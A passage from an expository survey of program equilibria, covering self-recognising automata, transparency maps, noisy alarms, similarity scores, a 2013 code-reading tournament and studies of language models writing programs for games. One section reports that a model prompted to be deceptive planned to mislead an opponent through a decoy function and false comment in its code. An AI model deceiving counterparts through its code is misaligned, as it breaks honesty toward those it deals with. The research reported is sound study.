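3. From each of these states, the automaton can still reach acceptance by reading the rest of the string.
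4. If another symbol follows the complete string, the automaton must go to a state from which it never accepts. None of the L + 1 states will do, so it needs one more.

This number is also enough, since the automaton can have one state for each number of symbols matched so far and one for a mismatch. For example, it needs seven states to accept only 01011.

An automaton with n states that accepts only its own code must have a code of at most n − 2 symbols. But an encoding that writes out the next state for every state and symbol uses at least one symbol per state, so no automaton encoded this way accepts only its own code. An unrestricted program avoids this problem because it can store half of its text and use it twice, whereas an automaton needs a separate state for each position in the text.

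The result depends on the encoding. Let F be the three-state automaton that accepts only the string 1. One can take any encoding, put a 0 in front of every code, and then change F's code to 1. F now accepts only its own code, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma it cooperates with a copy of itself and defects against every other automaton. If both players use F, neither gains by deviating.

This equilibrium survives even if each state lowers a player's payoff by c, as long as c is at most 1. Against F, a player then gets 2 − 3c by submitting F and at most −c by submitting anything else. Two copies of F never use the state for a mismatch, and Rubinstein's players would drop such a state. But a player who drops it here no longer has the code 1, so the opponent's copy of F defects.

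Vartiainen's second assumption rules out this encoding, because automata with one or two states would have longer codes than F. In fact, it rules out every encoding that lets an automaton accept only its own code. Suppose a four-state automaton did so. Its code would have at most two symbols, and no three-state automaton could have a longer code. But there are 5,832 ways to fill in the table of a three-state automaton that reads 0s and 1s, and only seven strings of at most two symbols, including the empty one. The same mismatch arises for any other number of states.

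Self-recognition becomes possible again if the rules guarantee that every input is a valid code. An automaton may then accept many strings, as long as its own code is the only valid one among them. For example, suppose F′ cooperates if the first symbol is 1, which again takes three states. Suppose also that its code is 1 followed by a number of 0s, and that all other codes begin with 0. F′ accepts every string that begins with 1, but only one of these strings describes an automaton. The code of F′ can be as long as Vartiainen's second assumption requires.

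This guarantee requires an umpire to do some of the checking, by rejecting invalid texts before the game starts. Both F and F′ also depend on an encoding designed around them. The counting argument does not show whether any automaton can recognise itself when the encoding is ordinary and the inputs are guaranteed to be valid.

### One automaton that reads for both players

In the other kind of game, the players submit ordinary programs. The rules specify an automaton that reads each program's code, and each program receives only the automaton's final state after reading the opponent's code, or a signal derived from that state. The automaton acts as what Duclaux and colleagues call a transparency map, a rule that determines what information one program receives about the other.

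The idea has come up in forum discussions of population games, where each round matches players drawn at random from large populations. *fixed points in mortal population games*, a post on a research direction proposed by Vanessa Kosoy, analyses such games without an automaton. Each player knows only the history of his own games, so defecting does not affect how future opponents treat him. Average play in every round of an equilibrium is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, so everyone defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

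Participants in these discussions have suggested running an automaton on the opponent's history or source code and showing the player the result, hoping that players would then learn to cooperate. The post's proofs do not cover this extension. They show that when players die at random and are replaced by new ones, some distribution of histories in the population remains stable.

In a one-shot program game, a single bit from the automaton is enough for cooperation. This example, too, is not taken from a published source. Let W be the text

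*if the signal is 1, cooperate, otherwise defect*

and let the automaton send the signal 1 if the submitted text is exactly W, and 0 otherwise. W has 47 symbols, including spaces and commas, so the automaton needs 49 states.

If both players submit W, both programs receive the signal 1 and cooperate, and each player gets 2. If a player submits any other text, the opponent's program receives 0 and defects. As with E, a deviating player therefore gets at most 0, so (W, W) is a program equilibrium. W is also unexploitable for the same reason as E.

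The counting argument does not prevent this, because no program has to recognise itself. W contains no copy of its own text and refers only to the signal. The automaton stores W's text, but nobody submits the automaton, so it can have more states than W has symbols.

The programs also don't need much computing power. As with Wärneryd's signal for two classes, a program that doesn't randomize its actions has only four possible responses: always cooperate, always defect, copy the signal or reverse it.

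The equilibrium holds only if a player cannot change his action without changing the signal. Duclaux and colleagues point out that such undetectable deviations are possible only if every signal is shared by at least as many programs as there are actions. Here W is the only program with signal 1, so a player who switches from W to another program always changes the signal.

### Accepting more than one text

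An automaton that accepts only W is as sensitive to wording as E, because a player who adds a space to W gets the signal 0. The rules can specify a more tolerant automaton, but cooperation is safe only if every text it accepts cooperates after receiving the signal 1.

Suppose the automaton accepts every text that *contains* W. A player can then write "defect" on the first line and put W in a comment below it. His program sends the signal 1 and defects, so he gets 3 against W. An automaton that accepts every text that *begins* with W is safe if programs in the language stop as soon as they take an action. Nothing after W can then affect the action, and players can add comments or spaces at the end.

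An automaton can also ignore extra spaces between words by staying in the same state when it reads consecutive spaces. It can therefore accept an infinite family of texts that behave like W, much like Nakayama's families of programs that differ only by added filler. But it cannot accept a translation of W into another language unless its designer has provided for that language.

What an automaton can recognise also depends on how the rules encode programs. Suppose the automaton reads a number instead of a text, and W followed by k useless instructions has the number 2ᵏ. W and its variants then have the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In binary, each of these is a 1 followed only by 0s, a pattern that an automaton can recognise with three states. If the rules instead write each number as a row of strokes, no finite automaton can recognise the family. An automaton that reads only strokes eventually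 cycles through the same states, so its answers repeat at a fixed interval, while the gaps between powers of two keep growing.

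## Receiving partial information about the opponent's program

A finite automaton always ends in the same state when it reads the same text, but other signals about a program are less reliable. Suppose that a program receives only an alarm, which may go off if the opponent has submitted a different program, and follows this rule:

*If the alarm goes off, defect; otherwise cooperate.*

The alarm never goes off between two copies, so two players who submit this program get 2 each. If one of them instead submits a program that always defects, the alarm goes off with probability p. That player gets 0 if it does and 3 if it does not, or 3(1 − p) on average. This average is at most 2 if p is at least 1/3. No other deviation does better, because the alarm is equally likely to go off for any different program. Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium even if a deviating player escapes detection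 two times out of three.

### Alarms that fail and false alarms

Bachi, Ghosh and Neeman (2010), in *Prisoner’s Dilemma with Talk*, study signals of this kind. Their players choose strategies and then talk. During the talk, each player learns the other's strategy with probability p and otherwise learns nothing. A strategy specifies what to do after learning each possible strategy of the opponent and after learning nothing.

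One family of strategies, here called Nice, cooperates if it recognises the opponent as a copy of itself and defects if it recognises it as any other strategy. If it receives no information about the opponent, it cooperates with probability q. With q = 1, Nice behaves like the alarm program.

If p is below 1/3, the players can still cooperate some of the time by choosing a lower q. Two Nice players then each cooperate with probability p + (1 − p)q, and each gets an average payoff of 2(p + (1 − p)q). A player who always defects against a Nice player gets 3(1 − p)q on average, which is no higher if q is at most 2p/(1 − p). At this limit, two Nice players each cooperate with probability 3p.

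| Probability p of learning the strategy | Largest q in equilibrium | Each player cooperates with probability | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 1/3 or more | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Bachi and colleagues prove that no symmetric equilibrium achieves more cooperation when the two players' signals are independent. They also prove that raising p never removes an equilibrium payoff. For example, if p rises from 0.2 to 0.4, a player who recognises his partner's strategy can act half the time as if he had learned nothing. He then treats his partner as before but catches a deviating player twice as often.

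The signals may also be correlated, because a conversation that reveals one player's strategy may reveal the other's too. With the payoffs used here, correlation makes the players cooperate at the same time more often but doesn't change their average payoffs. If p is 0.2 and q is 0.5, both cooperate in 36% of games with independent signals and in 40% with perfectly correlated ones. Bachi and colleagues cite a television game resembling the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the players talked before they chose. Players cooperated 42% of the time, and both cooperated in 21% of games, compared with the roughly 18% expected if their choices were independent.

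An alarm may also go off when both players have submitted the same program. Block and Levine (2015), in *Codes of Conduct, Private Information and Repeated Games*, allow for such false alarms. Each player chooses a code of conduct, which specifies what every player should do after each signal, and is bound to follow his own part of it. The players' codes also determine how likely each player is to receive each signal.

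Let f be the probability of a false alarm. Two players who follow the alarm rule each cooperate with probability 1 − f and get 2(1 − f) on average, while a player who always defects still gets 3(1 − p). Cooperation is an equilibrium if

p ≥ 1/3 + 2f/3.

If the alarm goes off in one in ten matches between copies (f = 0.1), p must be at least 0.4, and each player gets 1.8. Block and Levine derive the corresponding condition for slightly different payoffs.

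If the game is repeated, a much weaker signal is enough. Suppose the players play T ≥ 2 rounds, and the alarm can go off only before the first round and is never false. After an alarm, the program defects in every round. Without one, it cooperates until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The best deviation is to follow the same rule until the last round and then defect. This gains 1 if there is no alarm. If there is one, the deviating player gets −1 in the first round and 0 afterwards, instead of a total of 2T. Deviating therefore does not increase the player's expected payoff if p is at least 1/(2T + 2), which is about 17% for two rounds and 4.5% for ten.

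Block and Levine's main theorem concerns repeated games in which each player sees only noisy, private signs of what the others have done. For these games, Drew Fudenberg and Levine had constructed approximate equilibria, in which a player could still gain a little by deviating. Under certain conditions, including players being able to tell each other who has deviated, any fixed increase in the chance of an alarm, however small, removes this gain if the players are patient enough, because a small chance of a small punishment outweighs an even smaller gain. The players can then get nearly the same payoffs in an exact equilibrium.

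In an earlier version of the article, *Codes of Conduct, Private Information, and Repeated Games* (2012), the signal gives people a reason to tell the truth when they have nothing left to gain. The young may give a gift to the middle-aged, and the old can report whether the recipient deserves one. The old would normally not report, because doing so slightly lowers their payoff. But everyone chooses a code of conduct for life, and the signal may reveal in middle age that a person's code omits the report, in which case they receive no gift.

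### A score for how similar two programs are

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) let each program observe a number that measures how much the two programs differ, whereas an alarm shows only whether they are the same. A program in their model is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability of each action, to every possible value of this number.

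In the main example, each program observes a number and cooperates if that number is at most the program's threshold. The number is the difference between the two programs' thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn independently for each program. If both thresholds are 1, neither program observes a number above 1, so both cooperate and each player gets a payoff of 2.

Now suppose that player 1 lowers his threshold to 1 − x, where x is at most 1/2. The difference between the thresholds rises from 0 to x, with two effects:

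- Player 1's program cooperates with probability 1 − 2x, because its threshold has fallen by x and the number it observes has risen by x.
- Player 2's program cooperates with probability 1 − x, because only the number it observes has changed.

Player 1's average payoff is therefore 3(1 − x) − (1 − 2x) = 2 − x. He defects more often, but loses more from his opponent's defections than he gains from his own. Lowering the threshold further reduces his payoff even more. If he raises the threshold by x instead, his program still always cooperates, and he gets 2 − 3x. So two thresholds of 1 form an equilibrium.

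Any other common threshold between 0 and 1 also gives an equilibrium. If both thresholds are 0.5, for example, each program cooperates half the time and each player gets 1. There are also equilibria in which both thresholds are 0 or lower and both programs always defect. These results assume that the players can submit only threshold programs. If they could also submit a program that always defects, and it were scored as similar to a program with threshold 1, it would get 3 against that program.

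Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for such games. Any outcome that gives each player at least their minimax value is an equilibrium under some score. A score that is 0 if the players submit an agreed pair of programs and 1 otherwise is enough, much as one bit from an automaton was enough for cooperation. If the score is the same for every pair of programs, the only equilibria are those of the base game.

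The theorem also allows lopsided agreements, such as one in which player 1 always cooperates and player 2 does so only two-thirds of the time. But under the score constructed for this agreement, two copies of player 1's program count as different. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore add conditions that a natural score should meet. It must treat the players alike, no program may look more similar to a given program than a copy of that program does, and a player must be able to make his program look as different as possible whatever action he takes. They prove that in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best equilibrium then gives both players the same payoff. If one player got less than the other, he could do better by submitting a copy of the other's program.

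Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate from such a score. Their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma has a continuous range of actions, with payoffs of −1 for full mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. When two networks took turns adapting to each other, all 26 runs ended close to mutual defection. In another 28 runs, the networks were first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random networks. They cooperated almost fully after this training, but less once they adapted to each other. Of these runs, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77.

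### Transparency maps

Duclaux and colleagues describe partial information more generally. The players choose from a finite set of programs, and each player's program receives a belief about the opponent, which assigns a probability to each program the opponent may have submitted. A transparency map τ₁ specifies the belief τ₁(π) that player 1's program receives if player 2 submits π, and τ₂ does the same for player 2's program.

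For example, suppose the set contains two short programs and two long ones, and a program receives only the information that its opponent is short or that it is long. If the opponent is short, the program receives a belief that gives each short program a probability of 1/2. The same submitted program always produces the same belief, whereas Block and Levine's alarm may or may not go off.

At one extreme, the map gives the same belief for every program. A program then receives no information about its opponent, and choosing a program amounts to choosing an action of the base game. At the other extreme, which is the ordinary program game, the belief gives probability 1 to the program the opponent submitted.

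### When deviations are undetectable

Between these extremes, a program may learn a great deal about its opponent without learning anything that helps to sustain cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues identify one condition under which this happens. Player 1 has undetectable deviations if, for every program π he might submit, every belief μ his program might receive and every action x, there is a program ρ such that

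- τ₂(ρ) = τ₂(π), so player 2's program receives the same belief about ρ as about π, and
- ρ takes action x when it receives μ.

The definition for player 2 is the same with the players exchanged. The theorem is:

*If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of the pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the base game.*

"Pure" means the players do not choose their programs or actions at random. To prove the theorem, let the programs π₁ and π₂ be in equilibrium, and let a₁ and a₂ be the actions they take.

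1. Let μ be the belief that π₁ receives about π₂, and let x be player 1's best reply to a₂ in the base game.
2. By assumption, there is a program ρ that produces the same belief as π₁ and takes action x when it receives μ.
3. Suppose player 1 submits ρ instead of π₁. Player 2's program receives the same belief as before, so it still takes a₂. Since π₂ has not changed, ρ receives μ and takes x.
4. Player 1 does not gain by this change, because π₁ and π₂ are in equilibrium. His original action a₁ is therefore at least as good a reply to a₂ as x, the best one.
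5. The same argument shows that a₂ is a best reply to a₁, so the two actions are a Nash equilibrium of the base game.

Conversely, if a₁ and a₂ are a Nash equilibrium of the base game, the players can submit programs that always take these actions. A player who deviates then changes only his own action, so he does not gain. This half of the proof holds for every transparency map, so more information never removes mutual defection as an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

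The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose a program learns only whether its opponent's text is exactly the word "defect". The condition fails because no cooperating program looks the same as "defect". But any player who cooperates can switch unnoticed to "defect" followed by a space, so the players still cannot sustain cooperation.

The theorem also does not cover players who choose their programs at random. Against such an opponent, a program may receive any of several beliefs, and the definition does not guarantee that a single ρ takes the desired action for all of them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the theorem's conclusion still holds for these players if every program looks the same as some program that always defects. A player can then replace each program he uses with its defecting counterpart, and he gains 1 whenever the original would have cooperated.

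The theorem applies to black-box tests. Suppose each player's program receives only the results of running the opponent's program on a fixed, publicly known list of test inputs. For any program π, a player can write another that acts like π on the listed inputs and takes action x on all others, so the two programs produce the same test results. If the input in the match is not on the list, the players have undetectable deviations, and both defect in equilibrium, however long the list is. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that tests can deter defection only if a program cannot distinguish match inputs from test inputs. GroundedBot's simulations, for example, meet this requirement.

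The same reasoning applies when a program learns only the last state of an automaton that has read the opponent's text. Take an automaton with a million states that counts the symbols in a text and starts again from zero after every million. A player can add spaces to a program that always defects until it leaves the automaton in the same state as any program he pretends to submit, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome. The automaton that accepts only the text W has 49 states, but it sustains cooperation. Cooperation depends less on the number of states than on whether programs that leave the automaton in the same state also act alike.

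### An experiment with eight programs

Many transparency maps fall between these cases, and Duclaux and colleagues studied some of them by computer. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here and a library of eight programs:

| Program | What it does |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | always cooperates |
| DefectBot | always defects |
| TitForTatBot | does what the opponent does against CooperateBot |
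| DBot | does the opposite of what the opponent does against DefectBot |
| OBot | cooperates if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its opponent |
| DupocBot | cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that the opponent cooperates |
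| CupodBot | defects if it finds a short enough proof that the opponent defects |

With partial information, each program works out what it would do against every opponent to which its belief gives a positive probability. It adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the sum is at least α, the caution parameter. For example, suppose that DupocBot's belief is 60% DupocBot, 30% CooperateBot and 10% DefectBot. It would cooperate with the first two, so the sum is 0.9, and it cooperates if α is at most 0.9. DupocBot is then no longer unexploitable, because it may be cooperating with DefectBot.

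The beliefs give the highest probability to the submitted program and lower probabilities to programs that differ more from it. Duclaux and colleagues measured this difference in two ways. For behavioural signals, it is the number of opponents in the library against which two programs act differently. DupocBot and TitForTatBot, for instance, act differently only against OBot and CupodBot, so their distance is 2. For syntactic signals, it is the number of changes needed to turn one program's code structure into the other's, relative to the size of the larger program.

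To compare the two kinds of signal, Duclaux and colleagues defined a transparency level t between 0 and 1. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits of information, and t is the fraction of those bits that a single program drawn at random from the belief supplies on average. The draw supplies no information at t = 0 and identifies the opponent at t = 1.

Duclaux and colleagues computed all equilibria for each combination of transparency and caution, including those in which players choose programs at random. They also simulated replicator dynamics, in which a program becomes more common in a population whenever it earns more than average.

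With full transparency, both players always cooperate in some equilibria and always defect in others. In the one remaining equilibrium, both cooperate with probability 11/18 and get 1.5 each. DupocBot is the only program that both players use in every fully cooperative equilibrium, always with probability at least 1/9. Other cooperative programs can be used only up to a limit. For example, if more than two-thirds of the opponents were CooperateBots, DefectBot would earn more than 2. All 1,000 simulated populations reached full cooperation, usually with a mixture of DupocBot, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot.

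With partial transparency, full cooperation appears abruptly. When caution is 0.8 and signals are behavioural, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at t = 0.47, but at t = 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium exists and every simulated population reaches it. The table gives the lowest transparency level, to the nearest hundredth, at which Duclaux and colleagues found such an equilibrium.

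| Caution α | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

More cautious programs need more transparency to cooperate, and programs that require certainty need full transparency. Cooperation requires less transparency with syntactic signals than with behavioural ones when caution is 0.7 or lower, but more when it is 0.8 or 0.9.

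Below the threshold, the simulated populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges with behavioural signals. For example, at a caution of 0.9 and t between 0.34 and 0.37, populations cycle among four programs without ever settling, and both players cooperate about 20% of the time.

### What the thresholds depend on

The thresholds depend on how the programs use their beliefs as well as on how much information the beliefs contain. At every transparency level above 0, the belief about a program assigns the highest probability to the program that was actually submitted. A program that assumed it faced the most likely opponent would therefore always be right, but no program in the library works this way. For the same reason, every change of program changes the belief, so undetectable deviations do not explain the mutual defection below the thresholds. However, the belief does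 not always change enough to change the opponent's action.

The choice of library also matters. Duclaux and colleagues tried three other libraries, but only with full transparency. Every simulated population still reached full cooperation with the libraries of seven and twelve programs, but 97.5% did with the library of ten. That library includes a program that defects only against DupocBot, so DefectBot gets 3 against that program and DupocBot gets 0. As a result, when DupocBot is rare, it spreads very slowly or not at all within the time simulated.

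The results also assume that the proofs DupocBot needs in its matches with DBot and EBot, which are among the undecided ones, do not fit into its budget. If they do fit, both programs cooperate in these matches, and with full transparency 95.9% of populations reach full cooperation. With partial transparency, there is then no single threshold at the higher levels of caution. Fully cooperative equilibria exist in some ranges of low transparency, disappear as transparency rises, and return at a higher level.

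Whether more informative transparency maps generally allow more equilibrium outcomes is an open question. More information can expose a deviation that would otherwise go unnoticed, but it also changes the programs' inputs and so may change their actions. Bachi and colleagues proved that a higher chance of learning the opponent's strategy never removes an equilibrium payoff. Their proof relies on players being able to switch to a strategy that ignores some of this information. If players must choose from a fixed library of programs, the library may not contain such a strategy.

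## What human entrants and language models do with the opponent's code

Duclaux and colleagues chose the programs in their transparency experiment themselves, but Alex Mennen let other people write the programs for a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament he ran on LessWrong in 2013. He published the scores in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*. Each entrant submitted one function in Scheme, a dialect of the programming language Lisp. The function received the opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return "C" or "D". It played one round against every other entry. The winner received half a bitcoin.

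The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0, and mutual defection gave each player 1. If a program crashed or ran out of time, it received the payoff for cooperating, and its opponent received the payoff for playing against a defector.

### A tournament won by chance

The top three of the 21 entries ignored their opponents' code and acted at random. The winning program, by Margaret Sy, defected 80% of the time and scored 39. The next two chose each action half the time and scored 38 and 36.

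With these payoffs, a program scores one point each time it defects and two points each time its opponent cooperates. Sy's program defected in 19 of its 20 matches, although 16 would have been typical, and ten opponents cooperated, so it scored 19 + 20 = 39. When a commenter reran the tournament 100 times, the program averaged 35.0 points and came third. The table shows some of the entries.

| Entry | What it did | Tournament score | Average over 100 reruns |
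|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | cooperated with CooperateBots; otherwise waited nine seconds and defected | 33 | 37.1 |
| selbram | simulated its opponent and applied a further test; defected in every match of the tournament | 34 | 36.2 |
| Margaret Sy | defected at random 80% of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| BloodyShrimp | simulated its opponent and checked whether the opponent's code changed size | 34 | 34.4 |
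| Three CooperateBots | always cooperated | 24, 26 and 28 | 26.1 each |
| SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot | searched the opponent's code for words such as "quine" and "eval" | 20 | 24.2 |

The two best programs in the reruns did read code, but they defected almost all the time. The average scores suggest why this worked. A CooperateBot averaged 26.1 points, so about 13 of its 20 opponents cooperated. If selbram's program also defected throughout the reruns, its average of 36.2 points implies that about eight did. Always cooperating therefore gained 10 points from five more cooperators but lost the 20 points that defecting would have added. It would have scored higher than always defecting only if more than half of the opponents had responded by switching from defection to cooperation.

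### How the entrants used code

Simulation was the main technique. Many programs ran their opponent with Scheme's "eval" command, and several set a timer to stop and defect if the simulation took too long. Quinn's program had a nine-second delay, so an opponent that simulated it twice ran out of time and got 0. Quinn got 1 whether such an opponent defected or timed out, but the delay lowered the rival's score. This helps in a contest for first place, but not in a game where players care only about their own payoffs.

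Entrants also examined their opponents' texts, but mostly for keywords or length. One entrant's program tried to recognise itself, but a test for an exact copy, like the one in Tennenholtz's program E, would have been useless because nobody could submit two entries or copy another entrant's code.

The entrants' descriptions mention no search for proofs. One entrant, nshepperd, based his program on PrudentBot but tested opponents by simulating them. He had removed the check that lets PrudentBot exploit unconditional cooperators, and regretted it when the entries included three CooperateBots. His program also crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that itself used "eval".

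The tournament is weak evidence about reading code in general because of such errors, the many simple opponents and the single round per match. It does show that a program designed for sophisticated opponents can do badly when few of them enter. For example, selbram had expected many more programs that copied their opponents' actions, and therefore more mutual cooperation.

### Can language models predict what a program will do?

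Language models can now write such programs, and they can read an opponent's code before writing a reply. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing only the reading. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from the Axelrod Python library. These strategies respond to past moves, not to the opponent's code. Twelve models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

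Some models answered "yes" or "no" immediately, and then again after writing out their reasoning. Two others, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, reason before every answer. To make sure the models did not rely on descriptive names like "TitForTat", the researchers also tested them on obfuscated code, with comments removed and names replaced by random strings. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

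| Model | Original code, immediate answer | Original code, with reasoning | Obfuscated code, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | – | 87.6 | 84.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 80.1 | 86.7 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.7 | 86.3 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 59.8 | 83.8 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 72.6 | 83.4 | 78.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder (32B) | 68.5 | 83.0 | 75.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 82.6 | 83.4 |
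| GPT-4.1 Nano | 60.2 | 82.2 | 68.9 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 49.4 | 80.1 | 72.2 |
| Mistral Small (24B) | 40.2 | 79.7 | 73.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 56.4 | 75.1 | 65.6 |

Every model that could answer with or without reasoning did better with it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the effect of obfuscation as minor, which fits the strongest models better than the smaller ones. GPT-4.1 lost 1.3 points and GPT-4.1 Nano lost 13.3. All these models date from 2024 or 2025, and later models may score higher.

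The best models predicted more than five in six strategies correctly. The paper does not report how many of the 239 strategies always cooperate, so readers cannot compare this score with that of giving the more common answer every time. Models were less accurate on the 85 strategies that use randomness, where the right answer may depend on chance. A program with black-box access would not need to predict the other strategies, because it could run each one for ten rounds, which is how the researchers obtained the correct answers.

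Occasional mistakes need not prevent cooperation, as the example of the unreliable alarm showed, but that alarm is equally likely to catch every deviation. If a model reads the code, a deviating player can look for a program that the model misreads. The benchmark tests this only with obfuscated names.

### Programs written by a language model

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had Kimi K2 write programs for both players in two games. One was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the other, the Coin Game, two players move around a grid and collect coins of two colours. A player gains 1 point for each coin, but the opponent loses 2 points if the coin is the opponent's colour, so leaving those coins alone is a form of cooperation.

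The model first described a strategy in words and then turned it into a Python program. During a match, this program received the opponent's current source code and could also respond to earlier moves. After each match, the model saw the opponent's code and the results, and wrote a new program for the next one. Each run consisted of ten matches, and the researchers made ten runs for each pairing of three prompts:

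- The **payoff-maximising** prompt told the model only to maximise and defend its score.
- The **cooperative** prompt told it to do so as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming its opponent.
- The **deceptive** prompt allowed it to mislead its opponent, including through the code itself.

Players with any of the prompts generally scored highest against a cooperative player. The other two types moderately exploited cooperative players, but deceptive players did not do much better than their opponents.

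To find out whether the programs used the code they received, the researchers traced that code through each program's variables, function calls and conditions. In both games, the programs used it most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the first match, the model had not yet seen any of its opponent's code, so only its program could read it. From the second match on, the model could read the opponent's previous program and write a response to it that didn't use the opponent's current code.

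The replies were still closely related to the opponents' code. The researchers used GPT-4o as a judge, and it classed only 9.9% of cases as showing no reaction to the opponent's previous program. Cooperative players mostly defended themselves against the opponent's strategy, and sometimes copied it. Deceptive players tried to exploit weaknesses most often, and only they regularly wrote misleading code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit-for-tat.

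Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner print one deceptive program for the Coin Game in full. The model had noticed that its opponent followed a fixed rule and planned to predict the opponent's reply to each possible move. It also planned to hide this behind a decoy function and a false comment. The finished program contains neither, and it has two errors that the paper does not mention:

- It passes the two coins to its copy of the opponent's rule in the wrong order, so it predicts that the opponent will normally go for the wrong colour.
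- It counts taking the opponent's coin as a lead of 2 points. The true figure is 3, because the player gains 1 and the opponent loses 2.

The program also never uses the source code it receives. Unlike GroundedBot, which runs its actual opponent, it runs a rule taken from the opponent's *previous* program. If the opponent changes its program, the prediction would be out of date even without the errors.

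### Are these program equilibria?

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful prompts spread. In the Coin Game, payoff-maximising players took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative players was stable, and so was a population of deceptive players.

The paper calls these outcomes approximate program equilibria, but the simulation compares only three prompts. The researchers did not test whether a player could gain by submitting some other program.

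In a separate experiment, DeepSeek-V3 was prompted to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. Two copies of the model wrote their programs independently, and the programs then played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Over ten runs, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated in 305 of 306 cases.

This shows that programs with different texts can cooperate, but not that they did so because they recognised a similarity. The prompt also suggested starting with cooperation and using tit-for-tat if the analysis of the code was inconclusive. Two tit-for-tat programs would cooperate without reading any code. One could separate the two explanations by giving the programs an opponent that looks similar but defects.

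### Parameters in place of program text

A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, replace the program text with such numbers. In their simplest model, each player chooses one number θ between −5 and 5, and player 1 cooperates with probability

p₁ = σ(θ₁ + γθ₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

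The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = ½. Player 2's probability p₂ has the same formula with the two parameters exchanged. The coupling γ determines how strongly each player responds to the other's parameter. If γ is 0, the players ignore each other's parameters.

The rules fix in advance how each player responds to the opponent's parameter, so a player with access to that parameter does not inspect it and then decide what to do. If γ is 1.5 and player 2 chooses 5, for example, player 1 cannot simply defect. If player 1 chooses −5, it cooperates with probability σ(2.5), or 92%, and player 2 cooperates with probability σ(−2.5), or 8%.

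Suppose the players start at θ₁ = θ₂ = 0 and each adjusts its own parameter in small steps to raise its own payoff. With the payoffs used in the earlier sections, player 1's average payoff is 3p₂ − p₁. A small increase in θ₁ that raises p₁ by 1 percentage point raises p₂ by γ points, so the payoff changes in proportion to 3γ − 1. Player 1 therefore moves towards cooperation if γ is above 1/3. For the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, which Todorov and colleagues use, the threshold is 3/7. In their simulations of four games, players switched from defection to cooperation close to the predicted thresholds.

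But learning to cooperate does not guarantee an equilibrium. Todorov and colleagues checked whether a player could gain by changing his parameter when both parameters are 5, the most cooperative choice. He could not with γ = 1.5, but he could with γ = 0.7, which is also above the threshold. In the second case, if he lowers his parameter to about −4.7, he cooperates only about a quarter of the time while his opponent still cooperates about 85% of the time, and his payoff rises from 3 to almost 4. Small steps do not lead him there, because lowering the parameter slightly reduces his payoff.

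In a more flexible version, a small neural network also affects the probability of cooperation. Near the starting point, the important ratio is how sensitive the players' behaviour is to the opponent's parameter relative to their own, and its threshold is the same as for γ. In some runs, the players also learned these sensitivities instead of having them fixed by the rules. They reached high payoffs when the initial ratio was 1.5, but not reliably when both sensitivities started at zero.
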